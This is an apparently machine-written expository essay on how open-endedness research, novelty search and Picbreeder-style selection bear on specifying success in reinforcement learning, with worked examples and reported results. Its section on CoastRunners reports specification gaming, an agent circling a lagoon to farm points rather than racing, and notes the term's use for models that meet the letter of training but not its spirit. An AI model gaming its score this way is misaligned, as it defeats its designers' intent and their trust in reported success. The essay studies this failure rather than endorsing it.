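# Open-endedness research as a way to ease the specification of success in complex reinforcement learning tasks

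## Why success in complex tasks is hard to specify

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. This method has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, and developers now use it to improve language models at mathematics and coding. A designer has to specify how the score is calculated. This takes only a few lines of code in Go, because the rules determine who has won. For a task such as keeping a kitchen clean, or building a house that suits the village around it, the designer has to turn a loose idea into a formula. The program then learns to score highly on that formula, even where the designer got it wrong.

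Open-endedness research grew out of attempts to reproduce in software how biological evolution keeps producing new forms. Researchers in the field build systems that keep generating new behaviours, designs or problems instead of converging on one answer. Some of them think such systems could take over part of the designer's work of specifying success, because a search that collects many different results needs less guidance about which one to aim for. Two related approaches might also reduce that work. Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of solutions that differ from one another and are each good of their kind. Other methods learn the criterion for success from the judgements of people or other models.

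### Reward, search signal and success test

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) divides a reinforcement learning problem into two systems that interact in turns, an agent and an environment. The agent receives an observation and picks an action, then the environment receives the action and returns the next observation. Only the part that makes decisions counts as the agent, so a robot's arms and cameras belong to the environment. At every step the environment also emits a reward, a single number that measures progress towards a goal. The agent's objective is to maximize its accumulated reward, such as the sum over a fixed number of steps or the average per step. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and training changes it so that it collects more reward. The reward function is the formula or program that computes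 the reward.

A reward function often serves two purposes. It supplies the search signal, the score that steers training, and it stands in for the success test, the check by a person or a program that decides whether the agent has done the intended task. In some problems one number can serve both purposes. AlphaZero, a program for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, received 0 at every move until the game ended and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, so training maximised wins, which is what its designers wanted. Cleaning a kitchen is a harder case. Silver and colleagues use a cleaning robot as an example and suggest in a footnote that occasional human inspection could supply the measure of cleanliness. A weekly inspector can tell whether the kitchen is clean, but the robot acts many thousands of times between visits and needs some other signal to guide it during that time.

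Progress in the field has been fastest where a program can do the checking. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points to mathematics and code generation, where a reference answer or an executable test directly determines whether an output is correct. Many other requests allow several good responses, each of which may meet only part of what the user asked for, and there no single check settles the matter. (The paper calls such tasks "open-ended", in the sense that they have no single right answer. Open-endedness research uses the word differently.)

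### When the score and the task come apart

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known case in which the search signal failed to match the success test. In CoastRunners, a video game about racing motorboats, most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and they get no points for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would still reflect finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent they trained found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the course, it scored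 on average 20 percent more than human players.

Researchers call this specification gaming: scoring well on the written criterion without doing what the designer intended. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, uses the term in the same way for models that satisfy the letter of their training but not its spirit. The agent need not have understood the race and chosen to cheat, since finishing was not part of what it maximised. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a report on a contest in the video game Minecraft, attributes such failures to training that treats the reward function as a definition of the best behaviour in every situation, when it is at most flawed evidence about what the designer wants. In CoastRunners, hitting targets was reasonable evidence as long as boats passed them on the way to the finish, but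 it was worthless as evidence in the lagoon, where the agent could collect points without finishing.

Clark and Amodei proposed several remedies: imitating human players, having people evaluate the agent's attempts, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. They also noted that the inferred reward can be wrong. An agent that has seen many racing games in which leaving the road carries only a small penalty might conclude that it matters little in a new setting where the consequences are more serious.

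Rewarding the boat only for crossing the finish line would be simpler, but that reward is sparse (zero almost everywhere), and learning by trial and error depends on comparing attempts that scored differently. Suppose success takes twenty correct choices in a row, each among four options. An agent that chooses at random will succeed about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. All its other attempts score zero, even those with nineteen correct choices, so it has no basis for preferring one failure to another. Silver and colleagues, who are otherwise optimistic about simple rewards, state that learning over long streams of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback. AlphaZero could learn from a reward given only at the end of each game because it played against itself, so every finished game of Go had a winning side and a losing side to compare.

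Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, such as the targets in CoastRunners, based on guesses about what progress looks like. These rewards can do harm because some tasks are what researchers call deceptive, meaning that moving towards a higher score leads away from the solution.

Writing the reward function more carefully does not always help either. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers a designer, Alice, who writes a reward function for an agent, Bob. The paper shows that for some tasks and some sets of environments, Alice can find a reward function that expresses the task in each environment separately, but no single one that expresses it in all of them. She would have to know precisely which environment Bob will face. She may well know this for a boat on a fixed course, but she will not for a robot that has to work in other people's kitchens.

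### Specification as lossy communication

In *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims*, a doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, Dennis (2023) argues that computation has become so cheap and effective that the hard part of many applications is now stating the problem. Dennis calls this the specification bottleneck and illustrates it with fighter jets. Engineers could build a jet that is faster and more manoeuvrable in theory than any in service, but no human pilot could react quickly enough to fly it, so engineers design around what a pilot can control. In Dennis's view, algorithms should likewise suit what designers can state correctly.

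On this account, a specification is a message from the designer to the computer, and it always loses some information, much as a photograph does when it is compressed as a JPEG. A JPEG encoder discards fine detail that viewers hardly notice, and the decoder fills the gaps with something that looks similar. A designer also leaves out most facts about the world and relies on the algorithm to fill the gaps harmlessly. The statistician George Box remarked that all models are wrong, and Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If both held without exception, every specification would be wrong, and solving it would turn out badly. Dennis reads Goodhart's law as a tendency that good design can overcome, as a bridge overcomes gravity, so the useful question is how much harm a given flaw does.

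The thesis measures the cost in utility, the value of an outcome by the designer's own standards. Let U(best) be the average utility, in the true world, of the best available policy. Let U(written) be the average utility, in the same true world, of the policy that comes from solving the written specification. Then:

specification error = U(best) − U(written)

To split this quantity, Dennis imagines a corrected specification. It covers exactly the same features of the world as the written one, but gives each of them its true value. If U(corrected) is the average utility of the policy that comes from solving the corrected specification, then:

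misspecification error = U(corrected) − U(written)

underspecification error = U(best) − U(corrected)

Specification error is the sum of misspecification error, the loss caused by false statements in the specification, and underspecification error, the loss caused by missing statements. Underspecification error is never negative, since no policy beats the best one. Misspecification error is occasionally negative, when a false statement happens to lead the agent to a better action than a true but incomplete specification would have.

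A problem description can omit facts without leading to a worse decision. Dennis asks the reader to imagine driving down a hill when the brakes fail. The car is moving slowly but speeding up, there is a cliff at the bottom, and the driver can stop only by steering into a wall 200 metres ahead or another 800 metres ahead. The description omits the car's speed, its safety equipment and the likely injuries. Most people would still agree that the driver should steer into the nearer wall, because the car will only go faster and hitting either wall is better than going over the cliff. The problem is badly underspecified but has no underspecification error. A false figure for the speed would also do no harm. However, the driver could die if the description falsely claimed that the car would stop before the cliff or omitted whether the brakes work.

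An example modelled on one of Dennis's games shows both errors at once. A robot has to fetch two parcels, each of which is behind either a left or a right door. Opening the correct door earns 10 points and opening the wrong one earns 0. The robot can also ask at a desk, which takes time and always earns 7. Each parcel actually has a 90 percent chance of being on the left, so the best policy is to open the left door both times, which earns 9 + 9 = 18 points on average. The designer mistakenly specifies that the first parcel has a 20 percent chance of being on the left and specifies nothing about the second, so the robot treats the second parcel's two doors as equally likely.

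| | First parcel | Second parcel | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | left door, 9 | left door, 9 | 18 |
| Corrected specification | left door, 9 | asks, 7 | 16 |
| Written specification | right door, 1 | asks, 7 | 8 |

The specification error is 18 − 8 = 10 points. Misspecification accounts for 16 − 8 = 8 of them and underspecification for 18 − 16 = 2. Underspecification lost fewer points here because the robot went to the desk when information was missing. Smaller mistakes would have lost no points. If the designer had written 75 percent for the first parcel, the robot would have expected 7.5 points from the left door, still more than from the desk, and would have acted correctly despite the wrong number. Dennis also observes that in the original game, a safe option that gives most of the reward protects against small errors in the description.

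Dennis argues that after some point, adding detail to a specification makes matters worse. Suppose there is a third parcel that is equally likely to be behind either door. If the designer says nothing about it, the robot asks at the desk and earns 7, which is the best it can do, so an estimate cannot help. If the designer estimates the probability of one door at above 70 percent or below 30 percent, the robot gambles on a door and earns 5 on average. Dennis generalises this with a long series of independent games and a designer whose estimates contain random errors. A sensible designer first describes the games where a correct statement helps a lot and a slight mistake changes nothing. Later statements help less and go wrong more easily. Underspecification error falls steeply and then levels off, while misspecification error keeps growing, so their sum reaches a minimum well before the description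 is complete.

That curve depends on the set-up. A designer who made no errors would lose nothing by continuing to add details, and in real tasks the details are seldom independent. Dennis illustrates this dependence with a quiz of two true-or-false questions. If the quiz awards 10 points only when both answers are right, guessing scores 2.5 on average, knowing one answer raises the average to 5, and knowing both raises it to 10. If one right answer is enough for the 10 points, knowing the second adds nothing. Because the value of a detail depends on the other details the designer has specified, it is hard to say in advance where to stop. Still, leaving a detail out can be better when the designer is likely to get it wrong.

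Dennis's thesis deliberately sets aside the difficulty of finding a good policy by assuming a solver that finds the best one for whatever specification it receives. With such a solver, a reward given only for crossing the finish line might have hardly any specification error, although an ordinary learner could wander forever without earning it. A written criterion can therefore fail by describing the wrong task, as in CoastRunners, or by describing the right task in a form that no search can use. A method that fixes one of these failures may not fix the other.

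### What makes a system open-ended

Dennis is also a co-author of an influential attempt to define open-endedness. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, imagine an observer who watches a system produce one artifact after another. An artifact can be a policy, a design, a proof or anything else the system puts out. The observer tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer when two conditions hold:

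- **Novelty.** For every t and every T > t there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Whatever the observer knows now, something harder to predict is still to come.
- **Learnability.** For every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

A student of physics who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations surprising and quantum mechanics even more so, yet each theory makes the next easier to grasp. Television static shows why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. An observer can learn the statistics of uniform random noise, but after that the noise offers nothing new. A television that periodically switches to an arbitrary new kind of noise may keep surprising the observer, but past channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

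Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. For human experts, the successive policies of AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, were open-ended because each surprised them and they improved their own play by studying it. An oracle that already knew perfect play would find nothing new in them. For Hughes and colleagues, what counts as interesting depends on the observer's measure of error, which determines the features of an artifact that the observer tries to predict. Open-endedness also depends on the time span. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks drawn from some 25 billion variants in a simulated 3D world, produced fewer surprises after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues class it as open-ended only over roughly that period.

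Some other definitions of open-endedness do not require learnability. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, call a process open-ended if, at any time, it will later generate something that an observer considers new. They concede that an undemanding observer would count an agent whose goals are to count to ever larger numbers, and that their definition does not require the agent to get better at anything. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, define open-endedness as the autonomous and indefinite generation of novel behaviours, representations or solutions. Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley (2014) had a longer list of necessary conditions for simulated evolution, including a minimal criterion that an individual must meet before it can reproduce. Hughes and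 colleagues see their own requirement of learnability as a generalisation of this criterion.

None of these definitions mentions a task that somebody wants done, so a system can satisfy all of them without producing anything its designer would call a success. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this, warning that an open-ended system applied to the whole of mathematics might produce only obscure theorems. They also observe that novelty and learnability do not guarantee thorough exploration, since other researchers found that strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn could beat reimplementations of AlphaZero. So open-endedness can supply a search signal, but a success test has to come from somewhere else.

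### The hope and the case for reward

The case for dropping the objective during search comes chiefly from a 2015 argument by Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, which Hughes and colleagues summarise. The intermediate results that lead to an ambitious goal often look nothing like it, so a score that measures resemblance to the goal will discard them, and the search will settle on a mediocre result nearby. A search that keeps whatever is new and interesting may preserve these intermediate results and reach outcomes that direct optimisation cannot. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) cites biological evolution as a precedent, describing it as an undirected research and development programme that led, in one branch of life, to human intelligence. Sigaud and colleagues add that designers cannot write reward functions in advance for tasks they cannot anticipate.

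Silver and colleagues take almost the opposite view. Their "reward is enough" hypothesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. This is a stronger claim than the older reward hypothesis, which is only that rewards can represent all goals. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception, movement, planning and a memory for where it buried its nuts, and these abilities need no separate rewards. The choice of reward may hardly matter if the environment is rich enough. An agent given one point for every round pebble might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent tools and eventually start a company that collects pebbles. Silver and colleagues cite AlphaZero as practical evidence, because it learned openings, tactics and endgames from a reward for winning alone. They do not guarantee how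 quickly such learning would work, and they accept that one can construct environments in which it fails.

Critics have objected to the hypothesis on several grounds. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object to its reliance on a single number. The online essay *Reward Is Not Enough* uses the example of designing the brain of a bird that must learn to sing. Giving a higher score for better song would not be enough, because the bird also has to decide how long to practise and how long to forage.

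Silver and colleagues offer the pebble collector as a path to intelligence, and it may be one. But as a way of getting a particular task done, it repeats the CoastRunners problem with a much more capable agent, which would pursue pebbles whatever its designer had in mind. The hypothesis is about which abilities will emerge, so it can be true even if the specification is wrong. The precedent of evolution has the same limit. Silver and colleagues describe evolution as maximising reproductive success, while *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* calls it undirected. Both descriptions fit, because survival filtered the results without prescribing their form. On either description, nobody specified human intelligence in advance, so evolution is weak evidence that a search without a stated objective will produce what a designer asked for.

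Whether indirect search and learned criteria really lighten the designer's work has to come out of particular systems. Four questions make those systems comparable:

1. Which part of the specification did the researchers remove? It may have been the search signal, the success test, the training environments or the reward code.
2. What did they still write by hand? A measure of how far two behaviours differ, or a list of permitted environments, can carry as many assumptions as a reward function.
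3. Who or what judged success, and did that judge also steer the search?
4. What went wrong, and did the fault lie in the criterion or in the search?

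## Novelty search: solving a maze without rewarding progress

Novelty search scores each attempt at a task by how much it differs from earlier attempts, ignoring how close it came to succeeding. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested it on simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze or walk on two legs. They changed the search signal but kept the robots and the learning algorithm the same, so the experiments come close to isolating one part of the specification.

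### Deception in a maze

The robot has a fixed time to get from the start of a flat maze to the goal. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest wall in different directions, and four more roughly indicate the direction of the goal. A small neural network, the robot's policy, turns these readings into steering and driving forces. The task is to find a network that can drive the robot to the goal, rather than to plan a route on a map.

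Lehman and Stanley searched for this network with an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps a population of candidates (250 networks here), tests each one, copies the high scorers with small random changes and discards the low scorers. The score, called fitness, plays the role of reward in reinforcement learning, except that a candidate gets one number for its whole attempt. Their algorithm, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), starts with very small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, so simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones.

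The natural thing to reward is finishing near the goal, so the objective-based runs used this fitness function:

fitness = b − d

Here d is the straight-line distance between the robot's final position and the goal, and b is a constant that keeps the fitness positive. This measure would work well in an empty room, but some corridors in the maze lead towards the goal and then stop at a wall. A robot at the end of one of them has a small d, so any small change to its network that brings it back out lowers its fitness. In the harder of the two mazes, a robot has to pass through areas much further from the goal before it can approach the goal. The population therefore collects in the dead ends.

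This makes the maze deceptive. Lehman and Stanley compare deception to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls, so the wearer has to push their fingers further in before they can get out. They use the term "stepping stones" for the intermediate results that a search has to pass through, and they criticize objectives because a measure of progress often scores these results poorly.

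Deception differs from the specification gaming in CoastRunners because a robot that maximised this fitness function would be at the goal. A designer could fix the function by measuring distance along the corridors, but that requires already knowing the route through the maze, and nobody has the equivalent knowledge in harder tasks.

### How the algorithm works

Novelty search replaces the fitness function with a measure of difference. In the maze, each round goes as follows:

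1. Run each network and record its behaviour descriptor, which is the x and y position where the robot stopped. The route does not count.
2. Find the k nearest stopping points among the current population and an archive of past ones, and average the distances to them. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and used squared straight-line distance.
3. If this average exceeds a threshold, add the robot's stopping point to the archive for good.
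4. Choose the networks with the highest averages as parents of new networks.
5. Check whether any robot stopped within five units of the goal. If one did, end the search.

The average in step 2 is the sparseness of the area around the stopping point, and it serves as the novelty score. For a behaviour x with nearest neighbours μ₁ to μₖ:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

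As a small example, let k be 3 and put the goal at (50, 60), with a wall just below it. Robot A drives up a dead end and stops at (50, 50), 10 units from the goal. Earlier robots made the same mistake, and the three nearest stopped at (49, 50), (50, 48) and (53, 50). Robot B ends up in a remote corner at (10, 30), 50 units from the goal, and its nearest neighbours are at (10, 33), (14, 30) and (10, 25). Their scores are:

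novelty of A = (1 + 4 + 9) / 3 ≈ 4.7

novelty of B = (9 + 16 + 25) / 3 ≈ 16.7

The fitness function would favour A, but novelty search favours B. At the maze runs' starting threshold of 6, only B enters the archive. B's advantage is temporary. If three later robots each stop one unit away from B, its score falls to 1, and the search moves on to places where fewer robots have been.

Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search does not wander forever, even though there are endlessly many different networks, because huge numbers of them take the robot to the same final position and so count as one behaviour. The maze walls limit the remaining behaviours. Once robots have crashed into all the nearby walls, a network can earn a high novelty score only by avoiding them, so the population picks up some skill at navigation although nothing rewards navigation as such.

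The goal still matters in step 5. Lehman and Stanley removed progress from the search signal but kept a hand-written success test, which did not affect which networks reproduced. Without the test, they point out, the search could continue long after a robot had reached the goal, producing robots that stop in slightly different places. The compass sensors also carry information about the goal, but the robots had them in both kinds of search.

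### Results in the mazes and on two legs

For comparison, Lehman and Stanley also ran NEAT with random scores in the mazes. In the table below, an evaluation is one trial of one network, and a maze run could use up to 250,000 evaluations.

| Task | Novelty search | Objective-based search | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, 40 runs | 40 solved, 18,274 evaluations on average | 40 solved, 56,334 evaluations on average | 21 solved |
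| Hard maze, 40 runs | 39 solved, 35,109 evaluations on average | 3 solved | 4 solved |
| Walking, 50 runs | 4.04 metres on average, best 13.7 | 2.88 metres on average, best 6.8 | not tried |

A later passage of the paper reports four successes for objective-based search in the hard maze. The fitness function worked, though slowly, in the medium maze but was no better than chance in the hard one. Novelty search also found smaller networks, averaging about 25 connections in the medium maze, compared with 67 for objective-based search.

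Lehman and Stanley designed these mazes to be deceptive, so the results show that deception can defeat an objective, but not how common it is. Walking is a fairer test because it was already a popular problem. The simulated robot had two legs with six controllable joint movements, and its only sensors detected whether each foot was on the ground. It had 15 seconds to get as far as it could, and the fitness function was the squared distance travelled. For novelty search, the descriptor was the robot's position at one-second intervals, so two gaits ending at the same spot could still count as different.

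Untrained robots fall over. Rewarding distance favours those that fall furthest forward and penalises a robot that starts to swing its legs rhythmically but topples sooner. Novelty search rewards any new way of falling until the easy ones run out, after which staying upright is one of the few new behaviours left. Four fifths of its runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40 percent of the objective-based runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps. On average, its robots travelled just over a metre further, a statistically significant gain but a much less dramatic one than in the maze, and its results varied more from run to run. The behaviour descriptor also contained timing information that the fitness function lacked. Lehman and Stanley argue that putting timing into the fitness function would have favoured a particular style of walking.

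### Picbreeder

It is much harder to write a program that checks whether a picture is interesting than one that checks whether a robot has reached a point on a map. Secretan, Beato and colleagues argue in *Picbreeder* that people are the natural judges where fitness is subjective or difficult to express formally. Picbreeder was a website, open from 2008 until about 2016, where visitors bred images. It showed them 15 at a time, each drawn by a small neural network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns its brightness and colour. Visitors picked the images they liked, the site produced mutated offspring, and they repeated this until they had an image worth publishing. Other visitors could then continue breeding from the published image. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counted almost 10,000 images and more than 1,000 users after seven years.

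Some of the images are recognisable as butterflies, cars or faces, but their ancestors often look nothing like them. The best known is a skull that took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors include shapes resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, which users kept because they liked them.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to breed six of these images again, this time with each image set as the target. They used Picbreeder's own code for the networks and mutations, but replaced the human visitor with a fitness function that compared each candidate's brightness with the target's, point by point. They ran the search 20 times per target, for up to 30,000 generations per run, with a population of 150 instead of Picbreeder's 15.

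| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | none |

Even the successful runs produced bloated networks. Those that matched the crescent had about three times as many functions and nearly four times as many connections as the original. Woolley and Stanley attribute both results to the fitness function's reward for resemblance. It discards the doughnut because a doughnut does not look like a skull, and it favours networks that correct one small area of the picture after another. They argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would do worse because it would reject the true stepping stones more reliably.

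The comparison is uneven because Picbreeder's users could stop at any image they liked, and the researchers picked their six targets from the successes afterwards. Reaching one particular image is bound to be harder than reaching some image worth keeping. Woolley and Stanley report that people who came to the site with a specific picture in mind often found it frustrating, and that re-evolving the skull from scratch is virtually impossible even for a human. Picbreeder is therefore good evidence that resemblance can be a poor search signal, but neither method would have worked well for someone who needed a skull.

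An explicit target can also be usable with one search method and hopeless with another. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which gradient descent reproduces Picbreeder images well if the layout of the network is fixed in advance. Gradient descent adjusts all of a network's connection strengths a little at a time to reduce the error. Woolley and Stanley had seen a hint of this. When they supplied the correct layout for the simple pattern and let evolution adjust only the connection strengths, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

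### Replacing the people with models

Earle and colleagues also rebuilt Picbreeder, replacing its users with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In each session, a model started from a published image or a random population, chose parents for 20 generations, and then published one image with a title. The models had no target. A separate copy of the model rated images from 1 to 5, and the ratings affected which images appeared in later sessions. An experiment consisted of 2,000 sessions, repeated six times, mostly with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

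The models produced recognisable objects, including a car, but they tended to publish dozens of near-copies of the same form and to branch from the same few pictures. To compare variety, Earle and colleagues measured how widely each archive's pictures spread out in an image model's space of visual features. The human archive scored 0.681. The standard model set-up scored 0.614, about the same as choosing everything at random (0.612). On a similar measure based on written captions, people scored 0.730, the models 0.696 and random choice 0.692.

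Replacing a quarter of the model's choices with random ones increased variety without making the images harder to recognise. Drawing from a pool of 1,000 personality descriptions raised the visual score to 0.665 and the caption score to 0.734, slightly above the human archive. However, 10 to 20 percent of the images in these archives were dense, mostly grey patterns that meant nothing to a human viewer. Earle and colleagues suspect that the patterns work like adversarial images, which exploit quirks in how a model processes images. If so, a high variety score partly reflects how much the images confuse the captioning model.

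These results may not hold for later models, although Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor and repeatedly refined only a few forms. The replication suggests that, without a target, the outcome depends heavily on the taste of whoever does the choosing. Picbreeder's users already had that taste, so nobody had to specify it.

### The thesis about objectives

Stanley and Lehman generalized these findings in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, which argues that a search for something ambitious should follow whatever is new and interesting instead of the objective. They had put this as a riddle in their 2011 paper: "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* makes a more testable version of the claim, that the more ambitious an objective is, the less informative the resulting measure of progress is.

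They were more careful in the body of that paper, where they warned against concluding that novelty search is better than objective-based search and said that some problems would defeat both. The two mazes fit the claim about ambition, since the same fitness function worked slowly in the easier maze and was useless in the harder one. But few objectives are more ambitious than AlphaZero's, and its reward for winning was enough because self-play gave it opponents at its own level, which served as stepping stones. An ambitious objective therefore seems to be a problem when nothing else in the set-up provides the intermediate steps. The evidence supports this narrower thesis better than it supports the book's.

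Dropping a misleading objective helps a designer only if doing so makes the desired result achievable, which depends on what the designer specifies instead.

### The descriptor as a hidden specification

The descriptor in the maze is the robot's final position, and success means finishing in a particular position. A search that spreads its results over all final positions is therefore likely to reach the goal eventually. If the designer had described behaviour by average speed, the robots could have varied widely in speed without reaching the goal. Critics can fairly say that the descriptor contains part of the objective.

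Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, support this objection with experiments on a 100 by 100 grid. A candidate solution consisted of several points on the grid and succeeded when the first point reached the far corner. The other points were irrelevant, so including them in the descriptor made the search spend effort on differences that had nothing to do with the task. When the descriptor included only the first point, the search needed about 63,000 evaluations on average. With three points, 21 of 70 runs failed even after two million evaluations, and with four points, 29 failed.

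They then made the descriptor coarser in two ways. The grid is symmetrical about the diagonal from the start to the goal, so cells that mirror each other are equally promising. Folding the grid along this diagonal, so that each mirrored pair counts as one behaviour, cut the number of evaluations needed to about 27,000. Folding it along the other diagonal produces exactly as many behaviours but treats the starting corner and the goal corner as the same place, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded with this fold. Choosing the better fold requires knowing something about where solutions lie.

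Lehman and Stanley had found novelty search less sensitive to the choice of descriptor. In the hard maze it worked about equally well when they recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, which gives a descriptor of 400 numbers. It also worked when they reduced the maze to a grid of 16 squares, though it took about three times as long. But only 11 of 40 runs succeeded when they used the fitness value itself as the descriptor, which made all positions at the same distance from the goal look alike. Kistemaker and Whiteson suggest that the 400-number descriptor worked because positions at different moments in the hard maze are strongly correlated, so the extra measurements add few new behaviours. In the medium maze, where the correlation is weaker, recording eight positions worked less well than recording one.

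They also built a star-shaped maze in which a descriptor with eight positions outperformed one with a single position, contrary to their prediction, and they could only guess why. This suggests that common sense is not a reliable way to choose a descriptor. They concluded that finding a good one may be as hard as solving the original problem.

That may be too pessimistic. Kistemaker and Whiteson themselves point out that the designer has to know which features of behaviour affect success, but not how they affect it. The designer of the maze experiment had to realise that position mattered, but did not have to know which positions led to the goal. In the terms of Dennis's thesis, a designer makes fewer statements by choosing a descriptor than by writing a fitness function, and so has fewer chances to make false ones. The descriptor can still leave out something important. Lehman and Stanley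 (2008), who introduced the algorithm in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, said that the measure of novelty must fit the domain, just as a fitness function must, and that they did not mean to imply that novelty search was easier to set up. They hoped it would find solutions that objective-based search could not.

The archive may also compensate for some poor choices of behaviour measure. In *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) use small mathematical examples to show that the archive counteracts biases in exploration, including those caused by an inadequate measure. It can steer the search back to areas neglected because of the measure. But the archive stores only what the descriptor records, so an archive of final positions will not show whether a robot scraped along the walls.

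### Large and unbounded spaces

Lehman and Stanley tested another weakness by removing two of the hard maze's outer walls. Robots could now drive out onto an endless empty plain, where stopping somewhere new takes no skill. Novelty search solved this maze in 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2, which is not a significant difference. Abandoning the objective no longer helped, but it did not make things worse. The original maze's walls had made most easy forms of novelty impossible, which the designer would otherwise have had to do.

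A theoretical result helps to explain this. Doncieux and colleagues (2019), in *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective*, argue that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space, which in the maze is the space of final positions. Ordinary random search samples networks instead, and most random networks do much the same thing. Nobody can sample behaviours directly, because it is too complicated to work out which connections would give a network a chosen behaviour, but novelty search gradually achieves a similar effect.

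Uniform sampling can take many attempts to hit a small target. Suppose a maze measures 200 by 200 units and the robot must stop within five units of the goal. The target area is π × 5², or about 79 square units out of 40,000, so uniform sampling would hit it about once in 510 attempts. If the robots can spread over a square of 2,000 by 2,000 units, that falls to about once in 51,000. Adding dimensions reduces the chance even more. If success requires each of d independent features to fall within the right tenth of its range, the chance per attempt is 1 in 10ᵈ, or one in a million for six features. Real searches differ from this calculation because they take time to spread out and features are often correlated, as they were in the hard maze. But the calculation shows why novelty alone is a poor way to find a rare behaviour in a large space.

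The networks that survive may still be useful. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) hypothesise that novelty search keeps favouring evolvable networks, meaning those whose mutated offspring behave in varied ways, even after it has reached the limits of the behaviour space. This would make the search better at generating further variety, but would not direct that variety towards any particular goal.

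In *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, Wiegand (2020) argues that novelty search does have an objective, which is for the archive as a whole to cover as much of the space as possible while its members stay far apart. In experiments with a simplified algorithm in an unbounded five-dimensional space, the archive stopped expanding within 500 generations for every population size tried, and new entries only filled gaps in the area it already covered. The algorithm compared candidates' raw parameters rather than their behaviours, so the result may not apply to every practical use. Still, it undermines the assumption that novelty search will keep expanding by itself, as an open-ended system must.

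### Putting some requirements back

Lehman and Stanley addressed large behaviour spaces by restoring a little of the objective. In 2010 they proposed minimal criteria novelty search, which gives a novelty score of zero to any candidate that fails a pass-or-fail condition. All others compete on novelty as before. For the maze with missing walls, a designer could require robots to finish inside the original boundary, so a robot that drove off across the plain would score zero. The idea comes from biology, where an organism has to survive and reproduce but can do so in many ways. Kistemaker and Whiteson describe the method as using domain knowledge to shrink the behaviour space, and credit Lehman and Stanley with showing that it can speed up the search.

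A minimal criterion is easier to get right than a fitness function in one respect, because it does not rank the acceptable candidates. It therefore cannot steer the search into a dead end by giving higher scores to robots that get closer to a wall. But it is still a hand-written rule. If it is too strict, every early candidate scores zero, and the search has as little to guide it as a learner with a sparse reward. It can also exclude stepping stones. If the only workable route led briefly outside the maze, a rule that robots must finish inside would discard the half-trained robots that stopped outside it.

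Another reply is to combine novelty search with an objective. Novelty search doesn't reward refining a solution once it has found one, so Lehman and Stanley suggested passing its best results to an objective-based search for fine-tuning. They also describe a 2009 study in which Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment and rewarded novelty and fitness together. Novelty alone reached a solution fastest, but the combination's solutions were more precise.

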